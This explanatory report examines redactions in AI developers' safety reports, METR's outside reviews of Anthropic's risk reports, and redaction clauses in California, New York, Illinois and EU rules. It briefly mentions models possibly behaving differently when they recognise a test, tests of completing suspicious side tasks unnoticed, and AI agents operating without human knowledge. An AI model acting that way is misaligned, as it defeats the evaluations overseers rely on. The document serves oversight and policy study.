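METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* describes five redacted passages in the report on Claude Opus 4.6, each marked by a footnote. METR read all five, along with an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

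Anthropic labelled four of the cuts as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR mostly agreed but had three quibbles:

- One of the four intellectual-property cuts contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive.
- The public-safety label should also have mentioned Anthropic's operational security.
- Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost.

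These corrections are small, but readers could not have made them without seeing the redacted text. METR thought that publishing the five passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

METR's larger disagreements were with the argument. METR thought the model might behave differently when it recognised a test, which would weaken the evidence that it had no dangerous aims. METR also thought Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. It accepted that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

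A review of redactions does not cover information that a company leaves out of its report from the start. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the information it had shared only in private messages, some of which was important. For example, Anthropic told METR that a test of whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model's real performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to complete such tasks unnoticed, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in the other experiments. Readers learned of the problem because METR mentioned it.

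Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published a review of each version and recommends the review of the original. This recommendation is sensible because readers who saw only a review of the revised report would credit the developer with improvements that the reviewer had to ask for.

### May 2026: no cuts to review, but much left out

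METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers one section of a February 2026 report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR saw a private document with more of the evidence and drew on the five redacted passages it had read for the March review. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions this time.

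But the section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, signs of whether research was speeding up, and a survey of 16 employees. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

The survey shows how much an omission can matter. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents thought so. Five had first given a more worrying answer, which Anthropic had disclosed in the model's system card, and the company had followed up with each of them. METR learned privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no".

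The answer options were also too coarse. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%, so the published result would have been the same if all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%. METR also noted that the survey's title and framing might have led people to understate the model's abilities. It is hard to see how an attacker or a rival could use any of these details, and publishing them would have helped readers see how weak the survey's evidence was.

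METR judged that the section did not adequately support its own conclusion. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It accepted that the risk was very low mainly because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. In both March and May, then, METR's agreement depended partly on evidence that emerged only after Anthropic had released the model.

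### What Anthropic's policy requires

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy set out a written procedure for this kind of review, and Anthropic had revised the policy four times by July 2026. Version 3.4 lists four grounds for redaction: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list is explicitly incomplete, so Anthropic can redact material on other grounds. It does not include the risk of spoiling a test, so a developer that withheld the 200 questions in the invented biology test for that reason would have to cite one of the four listed grounds or give a reason outside the list.

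The policy's introduction gives two examples of details that need protection: training methods and the organisations Anthropic works with. It does not mention information that would help someone misuse a model. This fits the redactions METR has described, most of which protected commercial information. However, METR's reviews covered sabotage and automated research, and details on those topics are less useful to attackers than details on biology would be.

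Since July, the policy has required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public version. The company also aims to justify each one briefly, but warns that the justification will often be "very high-level". The policy does not specify who chooses the redactions, though the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. At least 200 employees receive the full text and can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. Before July, all staff with regular clearance received the full text.

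Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside review, but the policy requires one only when two conditions both hold:

- **The report covers a "highly capable" model.** This means a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research.
- **The report is "significantly redacted".** This means that it omits information a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that readers can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with it.

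The definition of "significantly redacted" is good. In the invented test, withholding the 200 questions would probably not meet it, but withholding the score and the threshold would. The policy also seems to let the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust decide separately that a report meets it.

The definition of "highly capable" is much less helpful, because it concerns only AI research. Anthropic could cut every biology result from a risk report without having to find an outside reviewer, as long as none of its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to fill this gap by requesting an outside review of any risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. But thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

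Anthropic has sought some reviews that the policy does not require. In an April 2026 update on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic promised to show the redacted text to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the cuts were appropriate. METR also reviewed two sections of the August report.

A required review can influence the next decision but usually comes too late to influence the current one. The two executives approve the report before it goes to the board and the Trust. The reviewer receives it within a week of the board and the Trust, and then has 30 days to comment publicly. Thirty days may also be too short, since METR's first three reviews took about ten, four and nine weeks from start to publication.

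### How METR has worked with other developers

In August 2025, by contrast, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and wrote its own report, which OpenAI reviewed before publication. Sato of METR later wrote in an online comment that the redactions were some details and wording of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

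The checklist was an important part of the evidence. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, but readers do not know exactly what OpenAI said. METR can at least comment on the cuts Anthropic makes to its reports, whereas the cuts to the GPT-5 report were in METR's own text, and no third party checked them.

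OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that they would check only for confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

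METR tried a third approach in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, writing its own analysis rather than commenting on a developer's argument. It examined the risk that AI agents inside AI companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used these models. METR (2025) had planned to repeat such assessments regularly for each company and combine them into a public report on the whole industry.

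This approach covers models that a company uses internally but has not released, which a review tied to a public release can miss. Combining the results may also make companies more willing to share embarrassing incidents. But METR's main conclusions are about AI companies in general, so readers cannot learn from them whether one company is more dangerous than the others.

### November 2026: a conclusion without most of its evidence

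On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had given METR internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and let it interview staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI.

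METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which works much like a public log of redactions. But some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

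Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a longer defence by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

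This argument is serious because, if faster AI progress is dangerous, instructions for achieving it are an information hazard even if no criminal could use them. But the same redaction protects both the public and Anthropic's lead over its rivals, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more to the company. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it a strong commercial reason to guard its methods.

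The argument is also strongest for withholding the techniques behind the speed-up. It is much weaker for withholding measurements of the speed-up, since Anthropic had already let METR publish the alarming headline. It is harder to judge for the analysis of possible bottlenecks, whose omission thezvi regretted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A rival could use that analysis to decide where to invest, but the public needs it to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

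To judge whether Anthropic has crossed its own policy's threshold for automating AI research, readers would need the evidence that the company removed. One way for a model to cross the threshold is for the rate of progress to double, if AI is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend points to even greater acceleration. thezvi gives METR's estimate as roughly double, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. The best estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and the range extends well to either side.

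Ajeya Cotra of METR read the study and the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. If Anthropic reaches the same conclusion, its next significantly redacted risk report must have an outside reviewer. McCandlish said the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stands.

In cases like this, two groups reading the same withheld evidence and reaching their conclusions separately would give the public a better check than either group alone. Scripps News reports that METR's staff had some disagreements about the results, so another group might interpret the same data differently. Anthropic's policy allows several reviewers, but it also lets the company give each of them a different section.

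### Who chooses the reviewer?

A developer that chooses its own reviewer could pick a lenient one. To prevent this, Anthropic's policy requires the Trust's approval and bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company. The people who carry out the review can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. The policy also rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

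METR does not accept payment for its assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that developers do give it access to models and free usage, which it uses in its research, so it has something to lose by offending them. Its record is fairly reassuring, since it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and had received much deeper access by October. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about catastrophic risk in each of these reviews, so nobody knows how Anthropic would treat a reviewer that found the risk unacceptable.

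Accenture, a consulting firm, is a more doubtful choice. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator that works inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund this work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but it still has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

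### What can the reviewer see?

A reviewer can judge only what the developer shows it. In 2025, METR had one interview with a volunteer and some figures it could not verify. That level of access would not stop a developer determined to mislead it.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels of access, so that developers and evaluators can at least say clearly how much access an evaluator had.

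| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| 2 | Also see some of the model's internal workings | Substantial | A significant jump in abilities |
| 3 | Full access, including further training | Comprehensive | A release decision that depends on the results |

The proposal treats time separately from access, because evaluators with good access may still have less than a week before a release. More time lets them design new tests and repeat doubtful ones, but a longer evaluation also takes up the developer's staff time and can delay the release.

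Developers can object that deeper access creates new ways to leak secrets. An evaluator that studies a safety classifier may learn how to evade it, and one that works for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge between them. The second risk applies to METR, which has worked inside or alongside four developers. The proposal would address these risks with security measures from other industries, such as expiring accounts, records of who opened which file, secure reading rooms and access only to what each person needs. A dedicated contact at the company could reduce the burden on other staff. These measures seem adequate for most documents, though a leak of a working method for evading a model's safeguards would be hard to undo.

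Embedding evaluators within a company goes further. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the researchers have company laptops, office space, and tools similar to those Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams use. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. This should make it much easier to check a company's answers than it was in 2025, when Anthropic had to find volunteers. OpenAI has promised to bring in embedded evaluators too.

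Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. But Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, unlike that of the banks, which can't dismiss their inspectors.

Giving an outside reviewer more access does not guarantee that the public learns more. METR had what it called unprecedented access to internal data for the November study, but it could publish less of its key evidence than in any of the earlier reviews.

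### What can the reviewer publish?

The table shows what power each developer had over METR's text and how it used that power. The October 2026 entry refers to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review for which METR read only the internal report.

| METR's text | The developer's power | Effect on the text |
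|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Review before publication | Three kinds of detail removed |
| Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Review before publication | None |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Redaction and veto | One minor issue reworded to reveal less about training |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approval before publication | No changes to conclusions or tone |
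| Misalignment, October 2026 | Redaction and veto | No redactions; minor changes to wording and method |
| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |

METR responds to the objection about vetoes by saying that it is reasonable for developers to review a text for confidential information, and that no developer has used the process to change METR's conclusions. The table supports the second claim, but it can include only texts that METR published. A reviewer might also soften its criticism because it knows the company could block the whole review.

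Anthropic reduced the first of these problems in March and May by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way. If the review had never appeared, people would have known to ask why. METR has said since March that it wants to limit developers to redactions and end their general veto.

The terms for embedded evaluators largely achieve this. According to UA.News, Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications and can request cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can describe the cuts in general terms and say whether it thinks they are justified. The November study does not test these terms, since it began well before the embedded work and was separate from it, according to McCandlish. If the same limits on cuts had applied in November, Anthropic might have had to let METR publish much more.

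The better terms don't yet extend to biology. METR did not review the chemical and biological sections of Anthropic's February 2026 report and says it lacks the relevant expertise. SecureBio has that expertise, but according to UA.News, it is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators. SecureBio carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results, while evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission.

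Anthropic has good reason to check text from SecureBio, a biosecurity firm, more carefully than METR's, because a description of what a model got right could itself be hazardous. That justifies removing particular passages but not blocking the whole review. SecureBio could accept those cuts and still tell the public whether Anthropic's conclusion was sound and whether any of the removed passages affected SecureBio's answer.

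## Redaction written into law

Until 2025, each developer decided for itself what to remove from a safety report and whether to disclose the cuts. Lawmakers then began to regulate the practice. California enacted its law in September 2025, New York finalized its own in March 2026, and Illinois followed that July. The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, works differently: the regulator receives the full report even if the public sees little of it.

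The American laws build on what companies were already doing. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) opens with findings that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The office of Senator Wiener, who wrote the bill, said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments".

### California's redaction clause

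SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model it releases, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report.

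A developer may redact these documents only where "necessary" to comply with federal or state law or to protect one of four things:

- its trade secrets
- its cybersecurity
- public safety
- the national security of the United States

This list is complete, whereas OpenAI's framework introduces its grounds with "such as" and Anthropic's policy allows grounds that it does not list. The list does not include embarrassment or the risk of spoiling a test, so a developer that withholds private test questions to avoid spoiling a test would have to show that the questions are also dangerous or a trade secret. A promise of confidentiality to a contractor is not enough by itself. Redactions must also be "necessary", so a developer may not remove a whole page if removing one sentence is enough to protect the public.

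The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the removed text for five years. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not make such statements about whether it follows its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

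The main weakness is that the law requires only summaries of the risk assessments. A developer that deletes the experts' average score from a finished report has to explain the deletion, but it can leave the score out of the summary from the start without explanation, because that doesn't count as a redaction. Most of the harmless figures missing from developers' reports, such as expert scores, participant numbers and alert thresholds, were left out from the start rather than deleted.

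The ban on misleading statements closes part of this gap. If the model in the invented biology test beat the virologists, the developer would be making a false statement by reporting that the model had stayed below the threshold. But a report saying only that the developer had "assessed biological risk and applied appropriate safeguards" might be true, and readers would learn almost nothing from it.

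### One removed threat model

Suppose the developer in the invented test is large enough for all of SB 53 to apply. Its draft transparency report has two pages on its threat model, describing a small group with some training, the virus the group would probably choose, and the laboratory step where it would get stuck. The developer wants to cut both pages.

1. **Choose a ground.** Public safety covers the virus and the laboratory step. It probably doesn't cover the general description of the group, because developers already publish outlines like that without apparent harm. If an intelligence agency supplied the laboratory step, national security might apply too.
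2. **Tell readers.** The published report could state: "We removed the name of a virus and a description of the step at which an attacker would probably fail, because publishing them would endanger the public." The developer may be vaguer if even this would give too much away.
3. **Keep the text.** The developer must retain what it removed for five years. The act does not specify when the five years begin.
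4. **Show it to someone.** No clause requires this. The state's Office of Emergency Services regularly receives summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally, but the developer writes the summaries and need not include the two pages. The Attorney General could probably demand the pages in an investigation or a lawsuit, and the five-year rule makes it likely that they would still exist.

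Readers learn from the notice what kind of information is missing and why, but they have to trust the developer's claim that the information is dangerous. If a developer cut pages to hide that it had only guessed where the group would get stuck, the notice would look the same as one for a legitimate redaction. The cut would be illegal, because a weak argument is not a ground for redaction, and the notice might also count as a misleading statement. But only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and nothing in the notice would raise the Attorney General's suspicion.

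An employee could provide that reason. The act protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control of a model that injures someone. They can report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. An unjustified redaction is a violation, so one of these employees who had read the two pages could report it. This is probably the best way to test a claimed hazard under SB 53, but it works only if an employee recognises the problem and is willing to report it.

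A federal contract may also allow a developer to omit the notice. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If an agency helped write the invented test and its contract banned any mention of the work, the developer might not have to disclose that it had cut anything.

The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that barely counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The act doesn't make clear whether ten unjustified redactions in one report would count as one violation or ten. Smaller developers must also explain their redactions, but the act sets no civil penalty if they don't.

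SB 53 can also make voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer must comply with its published framework, so if it promises there to mark and explain every redaction, it is legally required to do so. This gives the developer a reason to promise less.

### New York's two versions

New York originally planned to give officials much better access. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, required developers to write a safety protocol describing their tests and protections. Developers could remove trade secrets and dangerous details from the public copy. But if the Attorney General or the state's homeland security division asked for the protocol, they could redact only what federal law required.

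The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. The bill banned false statements and knowing omissions that were materially misleading. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

In the threat-model example, officials could have read the two pages if those pages were part of the protocol. They could then have asked a virologist whether publishing the laboratory step was really dangerous.

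The final version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), no longer gives any official an express right to see the unredacted text or requires developers to record tests in repeatable detail. It still bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, but no longer mentions omissions. The redaction clause is almost identical to California's, with the same grounds, notice and five years of storage. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

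The 2025 text let developers redact the public copy without explaining why, whereas the final act requires them to describe and justify their redactions. This helps readers, but it doesn't make up for the loss of official access. An official who had read the removed pages could have challenged a false explanation, but now the state may receive only the explanation the public gets.

New York's final act is slightly more demanding than California's SB 53 in one respect. It requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles matters such as setting thresholds, while SB 53 requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. New York's wording might support a demand for actual numbers. However, the act has no section protecting employees who report violations, so they would have to rely on other laws.

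The state could still recover some of the lost access. The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and may consider requiring further reports, including copies of developers' frameworks. The office could try to require unredacted copies, but a developer would probably object that the legislature had deliberately removed that access. The act does not clearly settle who would be right.

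### The European design

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, treats the regulator's copy and the public's copy as separate documents. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, a small number of companies according to the Commission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary. Companies that don't sign it must still comply with the EU's AI Act and show in some other way that they do.

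A company that signs gives a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The report is due by the time the model goes on the European market, though the office can accept an interim version and allow up to 15 more business days for the rest. The company may redact only what national-security law requires it to, so it can't withhold trade secrets or dangerous biological details from the office.

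The code also requires the company to explain in the report how it ran and scored its tests, how it elicited the model's abilities, how the results compare with human performance where applicable, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the office can ask for more.

For the invented test, the AI Office would learn the model's score of 58%, the virologists' score of 50%, the ten attempts and the reasoning behind the decision. It would also see some of the questions with the model's answers. Five samples are too few to check the quality of the test. If 20 of the 200 questions were faulty, a random sample of five would miss all of them about 59% of the time, so the right to ask for more is important.

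The public may get much less, because a company has to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only if, and as far as, they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, the code's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The company may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed.

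The necessity condition is hard for outsiders to apply, because they may not know whether a summary would help them assess a risk until they have read it. The commercial exception is also broader than the one in the Seoul commitments, which require a company to weigh its loss against the benefit to society. Unlike the American laws, the code does not require a company to mark or justify what it leaves out. In the threat-model example, the AI Office would read about the virus and the laboratory step, but the public might never learn that the company had removed anything.

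Like the governments that receive confidential material under the developers' own policies, the AI Office has no duty to tell the public whether a company withheld too much. But it has powers that those governments may lack. The AI Act lets the Commission demand more information, test a model itself, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As passed in 2024, the act allows these fines from August 2026. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, which is a much stronger reason to be accurate than California's $1 million.

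This design creates a new risk because one office may come to hold the most dangerous biological details from several developers, along with the weaknesses of their safeguards, which would attract spies. That is a good reason for strict security, such as reading rooms for the worst material, but a weaker one for keeping the material from the regulator, which would then have to judge the risk from the company's summary.

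### Illinois's auditors

Before Illinois's bill became law, the law firm Akerman observed that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is meant to provide one. It repeats California's redaction clause but also requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the act as the first American law to require such audits.

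The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of all documents the developer has published under the act. The developer can impose security rules, including making the auditor read the documents on its premises, restricting notes and copies, and requiring confidentiality. These rules are reasonable for a threat model, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to compare a long report with last year's.

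The auditor must determine whether the developer substantially complied with the section of the act that contains the redaction clause. In the threat-model example, the auditor could read the two missing pages, judge whether removing them was necessary, and check whether the notice described them fairly. METR has done similar work for Anthropic by agreement, but the Illinois act requires an audit every year.

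An audit could still miss an unjustified redaction. The auditor only has to describe "material deviations", so it might not mention a small cut. It must have access to experts in frontier model safety, but they don't have to know any biology. Without a virologist, the auditor might have to accept the developer's claim that the laboratory step is dangerous.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The act bans payment that depends on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business group such as the one between Accenture and Anthropic would disqualify a firm.

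The auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". The developer can therefore redact criticism of its own redactions. It needs a permitted reason for each redaction and must describe what it removed, but the public can't check that explanation. A better rule would let the auditor publish its verdict on each redaction without revealing sensitive details, for example "We read the two pages and agree that they are dangerous".

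State officials also lost access while the bill was before the legislature. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May, would have let the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency request a copy of the audit report with only the redactions that federal law required. The final act lets the developer apply all its usual redactions to that copy. Since the developer must send these officials a redacted report anyway, the right to request one seems to add little.

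Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests. Lawmakers evidently thought the state might obtain one, perhaps during an investigation.

Other changes strengthened the audits. The May draft had no rules on financial interests and promised the auditor unredacted materials only "as necessary". Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that later amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, the group Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the emergency management agency. The amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. This does not show which of these four, if any, wanted officials to see less.

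### Who can test a claimed hazard

An outsider can test a developer's claim that a passage is dangerous only if they can read the passage and know enough to judge it. The public benefits only if that person is also allowed to announce their conclusion.

| Law or code | Who outside the company is entitled to read the removed text | What the public learns about the cut |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Nobody, though an investigation might obtain it | What kind of information is missing and why, as far as the hazard permits |
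| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody, unless the new office can require it | The same as in California |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office | Possibly nothing |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An auditor that the developer hires | The same as in California, plus a redacted audit report |

The EU's arrangement is best for testing a hazard, because a public body sees the text without first having to suspect wrongdoing. Illinois's is best for informing the public, provided that developers don't redact the auditor's conclusions. No legislature has combined the two, although nothing about the hazards seems to prevent it.

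Developers can reasonably worry that a state office would leak a threat model or have to release it under public-records law. But all three state laws already exempt incident reports and assessments of internal use from public-records requests, and they require precautions to limit who can read the assessments. Lawmakers could protect unredacted threat models in the same way.

Redactions that protect trade secrets are harder to deal with than those that hide dangerous biology. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act defined a trade secret as almost any business or technical information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An elicitation method could easily qualify. None of the three state laws requires a developer to weigh its commercial loss against the public's need to know, so even an honest developer could lawfully withhold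 details that readers need to interpret a score.

Of the three state redaction clauses, only California's was in force in 2026. It might not apply to a document such as Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, because it covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the act. Even if it did apply, California's officials would have seen only the label, and not the text, of the passage that Anthropic had wrongly marked as intellectual property. METR found that mistake because Anthropic had agreed to show it the full text.
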